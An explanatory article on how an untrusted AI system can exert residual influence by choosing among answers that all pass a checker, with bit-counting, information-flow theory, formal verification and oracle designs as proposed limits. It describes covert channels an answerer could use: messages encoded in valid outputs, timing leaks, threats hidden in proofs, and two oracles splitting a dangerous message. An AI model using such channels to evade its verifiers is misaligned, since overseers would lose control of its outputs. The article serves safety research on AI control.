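# Residual influence when many distinct answers all pass verification

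## What a checker confirms, and how to count the choice it leaves

In AI safety, residual influence is the effect that an untrusted AI system can have on the world through its choice among answers that all pass a check. It matters wherever one party finds answers and another tests them. For example, a company might ask a powerful model for a mathematical proof, a chip layout or a piece of software, then run a trusted program that rejects anything invalid. The model can still choose which valid answer to return, and if it has aims of its own, it could choose one that serves them.

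Paul Christiano's essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) is an early statement of the worry. It imagines a hostile superintelligence as a genie in a bottle that can reach the world only through a filter. Suppose the filter lets through only correct solutions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, could pass and still carry an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. The filter works perfectly in both cases, but it does not test the features of the message that make it dangerous.

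Here, the answerer is the untrusted system that supplies an answer. The verifier is the trusted person or program that poses the question, sets the conditions and checks the result.

### Search problems, witnesses and NP

Suppose a conference has eight talks and eight time slots. The organiser asks an answerer for a schedule, then runs a short program to confirm that each talk appears once. The program tests nothing else, so it will pass a schedule that makes one speaker miss a train or puts a rival's talk in an unpopular slot at the end of the day.

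Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has a standard description of this situation. Roei Tell's lecture slides *P vs NP* define a search problem by a relation, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is an input and y is a valid solution. The task is to take x and find a y that pairs with it, or report that none exists. Here x is the list of talks and y is a schedule. The valid set for x contains every solution the verifier would accept, and all of them solve the problem equally well.

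A witness is an answer, or a proof attached to it, that the verifier can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A schedule is its own witness. To show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors besides 1 and itself, one such factor is enough, since a single division confirms it. What the verifier accepts as a witness affects the size of the valid set. The number 30 has six factors strictly between 1 and itself, so a verifier that accepts any of them leaves six options. Requiring the full list of prime factors in ascending order would leave only one.

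NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a fast program can check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only a look to check. P is the class of questions that a fast program can answer without a witness. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same class, but Goldreich's *P, NP, and NP-Completeness* (2008) describes a wide belief that they differ, which would mean that finding solutions is harder than checking them. A verifier consults an untrusted answerer because it has enough computing power to check an answer but not to find one.

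The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short witness. For example, suppose the question is whether every schedule that meets a long list of demands puts the keynote before lunch. One acceptable schedule with the keynote after lunch proves that the answer is no. A "yes" is a claim about every acceptable schedule, and nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of such claims. The claim that an answer comes first in dictionary order among the valid ones has the same form, because it means that no earlier string is valid.

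NP and coNP form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP questions begin "is there an answer such that", and coNP questions begin "is it true of every answer that". Second-level questions switch once between these forms, as in "is there a schedule such that, whichever group of up to half the speakers falls ill, every session still has a talk?" Each higher level adds another switch. Most theorists expect the levels to differ, but if P equals NP, every level equals P.

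These classes describe how difficulty grows with the length of the input, so they are of little use for eight talks, where a laptop can list every valid schedule in well under a second. Sixty talks have about 8 × 10^81 orderings, which no computer will ever list. Finding one valid schedule for sixty talks is still trivial, since any shuffle will do. The difficulty of a question therefore doesn't determine how many valid answers it has, and an extremely hard question can have only one while a trivially easy one has an enormous number.

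### Capacity and selection

There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 valid schedules. The answerer's discretion is its freedom to choose among them, usually measured in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, so a choice between two options is one bit and a choice among four is two. The base-2 logarithm of 40,320 is about 15.3, so the question leaves the answerer a capacity of about 15.3 bits.

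A list of eight entries, each naming any of the eight talks with repeats allowed, can take 8^8 = 16,777,216 forms, or 24 bits. The checker's requirement that each talk appear once fixes 8.7 of those bits. The answerer chooses the other 15.3, so it decides most of the schedule even when the checker makes no mistakes.

Capacity is an upper limit, and an answerer may use very little of it. A second measure, selection exerted, is based on what the answerer obtained. If a property has base rate p, meaning that a share p of the valid schedules have it, then getting a schedule with that property takes log₂(1/p) bits of selection. For example, a chosen talk comes first in 5,040 of the 40,320 valid schedules, or one in eight, so putting it first takes 3 bits.

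| Property of the schedule | Schedules that have it | Base rate | Selection (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk A comes before talk B | 20,160 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Talk A is in the first or second slot | 10,080 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Talk A is first | 5,040 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Talk A is first and talk B is last | 720 | 1/56 | 5.8 |
| One particular schedule, slot by slot | 1 | 1/40,320 | 15.3 |

Selection can never exceed capacity, because any property the answerer obtains must belong to at least one valid schedule. Choosing the opening talk uses 3 bits and leaves the answerer 12.3, enough to put the other seven talks in any order.

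The second measure applies an older idea. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring how strongly a process steers the world by ranking all possible outcomes by the process's preferences, taking the share at least as good as the actual outcome, and converting that share into bits in the same way. On this measure, an answerer that wants talk A as early as possible exerts 2 bits if it gets the talk into the second slot and 3 bits if it gets it into the first. Selection exerted is Yudkowsky's measure with the outcomes restricted to the valid set.

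One reader of the post objected that a process that climbs the only hill in a landscape seems weaker than one that finds the highest of many peaks, even if random search would be equally unlikely to hit either target. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns effort, a different quantity, since a problem that one kind of search cannot solve may be easy for another. The same distinction applies to answerers. Getting talk A into the first slot counts as three bits whether the answerer worked for a month to do it or simply wrote it there.

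A harder problem for a verifier is that the measure requires a preference ordering. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could tell that no mind wanted the exact random-looking sequence produced by thirty coin flips. His answer is that we should attribute a goal only if it saves more bits in predicting later events than it takes to describe. A single schedule almost never meets this test. Every schedule puts some talk first, so anyone can find 3 bits of apparent favouritism in any schedule after seeing it. A verifier can therefore calculate capacity from the conditions alone, before asking the question, but usually can't detect the selection exerted without already suspecting a particular aim or having many answers to compare.

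The base rate also depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, includes in its setup a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the various outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Counting every valid schedule equally is one possible default, but honest organisers may not choose that way. If half of them put the talks in order of submission, and talk A arrived first, then A opens the day more than half the time even when nobody is scheming, and its place in the first slot reflects less than 1 bit of selection instead of 3. The figures here use equal counting because it is simple and needs no data about organisers, but a base rate for something like "contains a security hole" could change a great deal with the choice of default.

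It is easy to undercount capacity, because the options must include everything the answerer can vary. In Christiano's essay, the filter reports after exactly ten minutes, no matter when the genie finished, because the timing of an answer also conveys information. Refusing to answer is one more option, which hardly matters when there are 40,320 valid schedules but matters a good deal when there is only one valid answer.

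### When the answerer picks from a few random options

Suppose the organiser removes most of the answerer's choice by drawing K valid schedules in a fair lottery and letting it pick only from those. The answerer is trying to pick a schedule with a property that has base rate p among valid schedules. What is the chance that at least one of the K schedules has that property?

Each draw lacks the property with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all K of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^K. The answerer succeeds whenever at least one draw has the property, so its chance is

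1 − (1 − p)^K, which is at most Kp.

The upper bound holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Here there are K events, each with chance p. The events don't have to be independent, so the bound also holds if the lottery never draws the same schedule twice.

With two schedules to choose from and a base rate of 1/8, the answerer gets talk A first with probability 1 − (7/8)^2 = 15/64, or about 23 per cent. The figure without any choice is 12.5 per cent, and the bound gives 25 per cent. One bit of choice therefore nearly doubles the answerer's chance of success, but the answerer still fails more than three times in four. If the base rate were one in a billion, two options would again nearly double the chance, to just under two in a billion, but the property would remain about as unlikely in practice.

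Choosing among 2^b random options, or b bits of choice, multiplies the chance of getting any given property by at most 2^b. The answerer therefore needs roughly n options to have a good chance of finding a one-in-n property. Eight random schedules include at least one with talk A first about 66 per cent of the time. For the one-in-a-billion property, a thousand draws would raise the chance to only about one in a million, and reaching 63 per cent would take about a billion draws, or 30 bits.

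This argument assumes that the options are random. If the answerer writes both of the schedules on offer, it can put talk A first in each, and the bound does not apply. Nor does it apply if the answerer cannot write the options but can influence how they are generated. The answerer's one bit may also decide something more important than a choice between a random pair would, and writers disagree about whether this makes even a single bit dangerous.

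### Many questions

Capacity adds across separate questions. Two conferences of eight talks each have 40,320 × 40,320 = 1,625,702,400 pairs of valid schedules. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the capacity is 15.3 + 15.3 = 30.6 bits. Ten such conferences give 153 bits.

Selection adds up in the same way when the properties are independent. An answerer with full discretion can put a favoured speaker first at all ten conferences. The probability of that happening by chance is (1/8)^10, or about one in a billion, so the answerer has exerted 30 bits of selection. Only 3 of those bits are used at each conference, which would look unremarkable to the organiser of a single event. If the answerer had only two random schedules to choose from at each conference, its chance of putting the speaker first at all ten would be (15/64)^10, or about one in two million. That is still very small, but more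 than 500 times the probability by chance alone.

Often the verifier worries about something happening even once in a long series. The bound for a single question extends directly to this case. Over n questions with K random options each, the chance that the answerer ever gets the property it wants is at most nKp, where p is the property's base rate. For a thousand questions, two options each and a base rate of one in a billion, that chance is at most two in a million.

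However, simple addition can overstate the total when the questions overlap. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives an example in which an attacker tries to learn a secret number by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which reveals at most one bit. If the attacker always asks whether the secret is larger than some well-chosen value, ten questions can separate 2^10 = 1,024 cases, the full 10 bits. If the attacker always asks whether the secret equals a particular guess, ten questions separate only 11 cases, about 3.5 bits, because most of the replies are a "no" that rules out a single value. The sum of the separate capacities is therefore an upper limit on discretion over a series, and the true figure may be well below it.

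### The answer as a message

Smith's field, quantitative information flow, measures how much a program's public output reveals about a secret input. It applies to residual influence if we treat the answerer's private intentions as the secret input and its answer as the output. An answer can pass the check and still carry a message to a reader. There are 40,320 schedules and only 17,576 three-letter strings, so an answerer and an accomplice who share a numbering of the schedules can send any three-letter string through a conference's printed programme, or thirty letters over ten conferences.

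Security researchers had mostly measured leaks by Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe a random quantity. Smith argues that this average can badly mislead. For example, two programs might each handle a 64-bit secret. The first publishes the entire secret whenever its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always publishes the last nine bits. By the Shannon measure, the first leaks a little over 8 bits and the second leaks 9, so the first looks slightly safer. But an observer of the first learns the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second must still guess the other 55 bits.

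Smith's alternative measures how much the output raises an adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try. By this measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second still leaks 9. If the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leak is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, the same calculation that gave 15.3 bits for the eight talks. Smith also notes that an adversary with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m times the one-guess probability, which is the Kp bound in another setting.

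The limit set by the count holds even for a cleverer code or an observer who already knows a good deal. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) uses a quantity called min-capacity, which is the largest leak, on Smith's measure, over all assumptions about which secrets were likely beforehand. It equals the logarithm of a sum that includes, for each possible output, the highest probability with which any secret produces it. No probability exceeds 1, so with 40,320 schedules the sum cannot exceed 40,320 and the min-capacity cannot exceed 15.3 bits, even if the answerer randomizes. The paper also draws on an earlier theorem that extends the limit to observers who gain from a guess that is only partly right, or close, or correct within several tries. Whatever the observer gains from, one schedule can multiply the expected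 gain by at most 40,320.

### Why bits do not measure harm

A limit on how much a leak can multiply an attacker's chance of success does not determine the final chance, which also depends on the starting chance. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a system that stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and then reveals the password of one user picked at random. The leak is 10 bits whether the attacker needs the whole database or any one user's password. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, which is still negligible, while the chance of guessing any one user's password rises from about one in a thousand to certainty.

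They suggest looking at the difference between the two probabilities as well as their ratio, which does distinguish the two attackers. But the difference is the same for a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 as for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and they regard the first as far more significant. No single number seems to capture every threat, and Smith had made the same point about the original measure.

The same goes for an answerer's discretion. Ten bits of choice over random options can raise the chance of getting a one-in-a-billion property to about one in a million, and that of a one-in-a-thousand property to roughly 64 per cent. To assess harm, the verifier needs the number of bits, the base rate of harmful answers and an estimate of how bad the harm would be. Yudkowsky's post illustrates the last of these with a switch that takes one bit to set and determines whether the world is saved or destroyed.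 In the conference example, the 12.3 bits that order the later talks may affect nobody, while the 3 bits that choose the opening talk determine what a visiting minister hears before leaving.

Harm can also occur with almost no selection by the answerer. Christiano allows that nearly all cures for cancer might wipe out humanity. If 99 per cent of the valid answers are harmful, an answerer that delivers a harmful one has exerted only about 0.01 bits of selection, and picking a valid answer at random would have been nearly as dangerous. The problem would then be the question, and taking away the answerer's choice would not fix it.

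Proposals for dealing with residual influence fall into four groups. A verifier can write a specification so complete that every answer meeting it is acceptable, so the choice among them doesn't matter. A verifier can ask only questions that have one correct answer, which reduces the capacity of the answer itself to zero bits. A rule fixed in advance can pick one valid answer, such as the first in dictionary order, which for talks labelled A to H is the schedule ABCDEFGH. Or the verifier can leave the choice to chance, by adding random constraints that few valid answers satisfy or by drawing at random from a list of valid answers.

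## The case for a specification so complete that any valid answer will do

If a specification is so complete that the user would be content with every answer the verifier accepts, the answerer can choose among those answers for any reason, even a hostile one. Nobody has to work out the answerer's goals or limit its discretion, even though that discretion could amount to thousands of bits.

On this view, no valid answer is harmful, so no amount of selection among valid answers can produce a harmful one. This holds only if the rate of harmful answers in the valid set is exactly zero. If one valid answer in a billion is harmful, a random draw will almost never pick it, but an answerer that writes its own answer can submit it. A check that rejects many good answers is less useful but still safe, as long as it accepts no bad ones.

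### Proof in place of trust

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of this case in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that mathematical proof can control an AI system of any intelligence because no system can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. The part that humans must trust can be very small. For example, Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python. Such a checker can test an AI system's proof whether or not the system is trustworthy.

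Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal centres on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will meet a stated specification. AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. Humans would keep control of the specification, with AI help, and no AI system would write the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to hardware, so that a DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof of safety.

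Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof will do. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. Even if this is right, it doesn't help with harms that the specification leaves out.

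### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) present a more general and more cautious version of the programme. They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. They grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide.

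The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a verifier can prove that a program opens a valve, but not that opening it won't scald anyone. The grades range from no model at all, through opaque simulators and then causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The highest grade needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Since people are hard to predict, a model can list a range of things they might do, and the specification must then hold for each.

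The specification describes which effects are acceptable. Low-grade specifications rely on human judges' intuitions, and middle-grade ones on hand-written rules for limited properties. Only the highest grade, which encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts, would be complete, and Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim to have it. They discuss using a conservative condition that is sufficient but not necessary for safety. They also warn that a measurable proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

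The third component, which they call the verifier, produces the guarantee. Its lower grades are kinds of testing. A grade near the top gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that the probability is zero according to the world model. In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, which has stronger protections against memory errors. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent in the relevant respects and the new one to be free of specified classes of security vulnerability. The world model defines what inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

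The guarantee depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case where the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound is 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. An adversarial answerer weakens the guarantee further, because ε has to hold for the particular answer it chooses, not just on average. Even a model that is wrong about only one design in a million offers no protection against an answerer that looks for that design.

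### What AI systems can already prove about code

Software suits this approach better than most things because a program's behaviour is already a mathematical object. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on writing code that provably meets a formal specification. The results varied widely across three languages built for such proofs.

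| Language | Specifications in the benchmark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference.

Bursuc and colleagues also report that success at an easier task, pure Dafny verification, rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In this task, the model receives a program with some proof hints missing and must restore enough of them for the checker to accept it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that draws on the same experiments, shows that the 96 per cent combines the successes of all the models tested. The best single model reached about 89 per cent. The thesis adds that the task does not fully test whether models can repair a faulty specification or build proofs within a large existing codebase.

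Language models have improved since these tests, so current rates are probably higher. But a success rate measures only how often the checker accepted an answer. Even a rate of 100 per cent would not show how many other programs the checker would have accepted, or why the model wrote the one it did.

### What a correct program can still vary

A specification for sorting might say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Every list then has exactly one correct output, but the answerer can still choose the program's sorting method, variable names, comments and the order of any steps that don't depend on each other. If it can swap two neighbouring instructions in 100 separate places without changing the result, those swaps alone give it 100 bits of discretion.

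The specification also leaves running time and memory use unconstrained. A program could pause for a few milliseconds whenever a certain account number appears in the list, and anyone who can time it would learn that the number was there. The verifier can add rules about timing, memory and code layout, but each rule closes only a channel that somebody has thought of. Working code can also contain security holes that no rule covers.

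Whether a program finishes can also leak information. Many tools for tracking secrets in software ignore this channel, and the informal justification is that it reveals only one bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues argue that it can reveal more when a program produces output as it runs. For example, a program could print 1, 2, 3 and so on, then freeze when it reaches a secret number. The last number on the screen would reveal the whole secret.

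### The refinement paradox

Information-flow security, the field behind Smith's measures of leakage, explains precisely how a correct program can leak its user's secrets. Its classical standard, noninterference, requires that what an outsider sees does not depend on the secret at all. Engineers usually build software by refinement, replacing a loose specification with a more definite one that allows no new behavior. Every such step preserves ordinary correctness but may break noninterference. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, describes preserving noninterference under refinement as an old and difficult task.

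Suppose a conference has two registration desks. A program reads each attendee's record, which includes a private note of whether the person has a medical condition, and the specification says only that it must send each attendee to desk 1 or desk 2. This allows four possible runs:

1. An attendee with a condition goes to desk 1.
2. An attendee with a condition goes to desk 2.
3. An attendee without a condition goes to desk 1.
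4. An attendee without a condition goes to desk 2.

An onlooker who knows only the specification learns nothing about whether somebody at desk 1 has a medical condition, since people with and without one may go there. Now the answerer supplies a program that sends everyone with a condition to desk 1 and everyone else to desk 2. The program keeps only runs 1 and 4, both of which the specification allows, so the checker accepts it. But an onlooker who knows how the program works can tell who has a condition by watching the desks.

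Morgan gives a still simpler form of the paradox. If a secret can have two values, restricting it to one counts as a refinement because this only removes an option, but the secret is then no longer secret.

Removing runs cannot spoil correctness, because correctness concerns each run by itself, but it can spoil secrecy, which depends on which other runs are possible. The attendee at desk 1 has privacy only because somebody in the other group could have gone there too, and the answerer's program removes that possibility. A program that sends everybody to desk 1 reveals nothing, but both programs pass the check because both meet the specification.

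### Hyperproperties and their cost

Clarkson and Schneider (2010) used the term hyperproperties for requirements that concern many runs together. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a program satisfies it if every run of the program is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, and a program satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of them. At the registration desks, the verifier could require that any two attendees whose records differ only in the private note go to the same desk. Only a pair of runs can break this rule, and the leaking program produces such a pair. Dalrymple and colleagues include hyperproperties among the safety specifications their scheme could use, and note that reward functions, the usual way of stating an AI system's goal, typically cannot express them.

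This rule does survive refinement, because if every relevant pair of runs in a set agrees, so does every relevant pair in any subset. The original specification fails the rule because it allows both run 1 and run 4. To get the protection, the verifier has to give up that freedom and let the public part of the record determine the desk. A weaker version could allow random assignment, as long as both groups have the same odds.

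The proofs also get harder, since each one must follow two copies of the program and show that an outsider would see the same thing from both. If one copy can be in a thousand states, the pair can be in a million. Somebody must also list the secrets and everything an outsider can observe, and if the list omits running time, the program can leak secrets through it. Sometimes an output ought to depend on private information. An attendee who uses a wheelchair may need the desk without steps, but the strict rule forbids using a private note to send them there, and every exception for such a case permits a leak.

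Even a perfect rule of this kind protects only the secrets that the program handles. The answerer can still build its own private aims into the program. It might divide attendees between the desks by surname, registration date or home city, all of which obey the rule, and its choice among them could favour somebody or carry a message. To rule that out, noninterference would have to cover the answerer's aims too, so that the program would be the same whatever those aims were. A checker that sees only the finished program can guarantee this only if it would accept exactly one program.

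### Dickson's objections

The problems described so far would arise even if the verifier had a perfect model of the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that for most serious threats it won't have even a good one. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

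Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a project that took Google years mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

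*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the position paper, argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove a machine safe. One could show that a virus cannot infect people by testing each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding that none can help the virus get in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which the co-author accepts. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is far less hopeful about the biology and says it would take something like a thousand years of progress.

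One commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their proposals included DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires no simulated bodies. The objection is fair, but this narrower guarantee is much less useful against residual influence, because an adversarial answerer can choose a dangerous sequence that is not on the list of prohibited pathogens. The protein test is closer to what the complete-specification view needs, because it errs by rejecting too much.

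Dickson also expects AI to speed up proofs long before it speeds up modelling, and thinks help with modelling may arrive only with superintelligence, when it would be too late. The defence answers that AI assistants can already help people write models and can look for counterexamples to draft specifications. His last objection is that a proof about a machine does not show that the machine in front of us is the one in the proof. The defence proposes cryptographic authentication, backed by secure hardware, to link the physical machine to the proof.

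*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes a monitor that compares real data with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. A critic commenting on the paper says that this would be pointless if we had a guarantee, and calls the hope of useful, sound models "risible". The objection to monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor tests that. The doubt about useful models is stronger where people are involved. The paper recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but describes it as unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for safety to be formally specified.

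The defence also covers steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking content. Its proposed remedy is a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct, rather than a fuller specification. The answerer could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice could convey at most one bit. If such a proof is too difficult, the verifier could settle for an upper limit on the entropy of the choice. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work would allow proofs of this kind.

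## The case for asking only questions with one correct answer

If a question has exactly one correct answer and the verifier rejects all others, the answerer can only give that answer or fail. This approach requires useful questions of this kind and a way to check the answers, but it doesn't require a definition of harm or a model of the world, as a complete specification would.

### Oracles that release one bit

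In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. The strictest design is Yudkowsky's Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. The user states a theorem in advance, and the AI system sends a proof to a simple checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't. Nobody reads the proof, so a threat hidden inside it, as in Christiano's example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would not reach anyone.

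Yudkowsky thought that asking only questions with one correct answer might work but would be close to useless. Few urgent problems depend on whether a known conjecture is provable, and researchers in his field spend most of their effort working out which theorems to prove. If the AI system suggested the theorems, it would again have many answers to choose from.

Simon Fischer's post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the design to every question in NP. The checker receives a witness, reports "yes" if the witness is valid, and discards it. Fischer gives two caveats about this NP-oracle. Without a "yes", the user can't tell whether the true answer is "no" or the AI system failed or refused to find a witness. The user also can't safely look at the witness, because there may be many valid witnesses and the AI system chose this one.

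Interactive proofs, in which the two sides exchange messages, allow the verifier to confirm many "no" answers as well. Suppose the answerer claims that no relabelling of the parts turns one large wiring diagram into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two diagrams at random, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the claim is true, an answerer with enough computing power can always tell. If the claim is false, the answerer can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

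Without random choices, a fast verifier could use interaction to check only problems in NP, but with them it can check any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, and it includes perfect play in many games on boards of any size. Fischer doesn't expect an AI system to solve every such problem, and is unsure how much extra work the system would have to do for the proofs.

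One commenter on *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* objects that a single bit may show only that a design exists. Nobody can build a device just from a "yes" to "is there a nanotechnology device that meets this specification?", and finding the design could still be extremely hard. Fischer replies that this is true of the NP-oracle, but that the interactive version can provide the whole design through a series of yes-or-no questions. This is correct, but the design is unique only because the questions apply a rule for selecting it. Fischer also names a more basic obstacle, the lack of mathematical definitions for the questions we want answered.

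Sometimes the user only needs to know whether an answer exists. If some input makes a reactor's control software fail, the engineers should keep the reactor off whether or not they see the input.

### Short lists of permitted answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to limit an AI system's answers without requiring a proof. Users of the low-bandwidth oracle write a list of permitted answers that they think could not help the system escape. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". Users could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

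The AI system's reward depends on what happens after it answers. For example, it might be asked which of ten companies' shares will do best over the coming week, with a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst and evenly spaced values in between. The reward must depend only on the current question, because otherwise the system could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless on their own.

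Two oracles can together send a dangerous message even if each one's part is short enough to be safe alone. Suppose any 5-bit message is safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, or 10 bits. The user asks one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if the user can't check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

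A low-bandwidth oracle can give a wrong answer because nothing checks the answer beforehand. The reward discourages wrong answers if the system pursues the reward, but a system with other aims can pick anything on the list. A short list limits that choice, and requiring a proof removes it when the question has only one correct answer.

### Questions whose answers are naturally unique

Several common kinds of mathematical question have one answer without any added rule.

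| Question | Why there is only one answer | What certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The prime factors of a number, in ascending order | Every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list | Multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime |
| The exact number of solutions to a problem | A count is a single number | An interactive proof |
| The value of a finite game with no hidden information or chance | Perfect play by both sides always gives the same result | Strategies that guarantee each side that result, or an interactive proof if the game is short |
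| The optimal value of an optimization problem | Only one number can be the best | A solution that reaches it and a proof that none does better |
| The minimizer of a strictly convex function | Between two minimizers there would be a lower point | A slope of zero in every direction |

Factorization is the easiest case to check. The verifier can confirm that 83 × 97 is the prime factorization of 8,051 with one multiplication and two primality tests. These checks remain fast even for numbers too large for anyone to factor.

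Counts are harder to verify, because a list of solutions proves only that there are at least that many. The sum-check protocol, an interactive proof, can confirm the exact number. Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and the answerer claims that "x or y" has three solutions. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise, so its four values should add up to 3.

1. The answerer adds the formula's values at y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that this gives 1 and 2 at x = 0 and x = 1, which add up to 3.
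2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, where x + 1 equals 6. The answerer sends the original formula with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and compares 5 − 4 × 7 = −23 with the original formula, 5 + 7 − 35 = −23.

An answerer that claimed four solutions would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x almost always leaves the answerer with another false claim, and the last comparison fails. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. A hundred variables need only a hundred rounds, although they have 2^100 combinations. Each round also has only one correct reply, so the answerer has no choice in the proof either.

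A full strategy for a game must cover every reply by the opponent and is usually too long to read. If the game must end within a moderate number of moves, an interactive proof can establish its value instead. Chess on very large boards can last so long that nobody knows whether an interactive proof would work.

For optimization, suppose a bakery earns £3 per cake and £2 per loaf, and can bake at most four items, of which at most two are cakes. Two of each earn £10. Doubling the limit on items and adding the limit on cakes proves that nothing earns more, because 2 × (cakes + loaves) + cakes ≤ 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and the left side equals the earnings. Every linear problem that has an optimum has a proof of this kind. Nobody knows a general short proof that a delivery route is the shortest possible. The verifier should also release only the optimal value, since several solutions may tie for it.

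A strictly convex function is shaped like a bowl with no flat stretch, so it has at most one lowest point. For example, (x − 3)² is lowest at x = 3, the only place where its slope is zero. But if the lowest point is at √2, no finite decimal is exactly right, and a verifier that accepts anything close enough accepts many answers, so it must specify how to round.

### Unique answers with many proofs

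A unique answer can have many proofs. Several strategies may win the same game, and different multipliers may prove the same bound on a bakery's earnings. If people see the proof along with the answer, the answerer can regain influence by choosing among the proofs. The verifier can prevent this by discarding the proof, as the provability oracle does, or by picking a question whose answer has only one proof.

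UP, short for "unambiguous polynomial time", is the class of yes-or-no questions with a fast checker that accepts exactly one witness when the answer is "yes" and none when it is "no". For example, "does this number have a prime factor below 90?" is in UP because the checker can accept only the full list of prime factors in ascending order as a witness.

UP contains P and lies within NP, and nobody knows whether it equals either. No program can decide, for every possible checker, whether that checker ever accepts two witnesses for the same question, so people have to prove uniqueness case by case, as mathematicians did for prime factorization.

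### Forecasts and the single posterior

People also ask questions whose answers cannot yet be proved, such as "will this drug work?" One way to make the answer unique is to ask for a probability and define how the system must calculate it.

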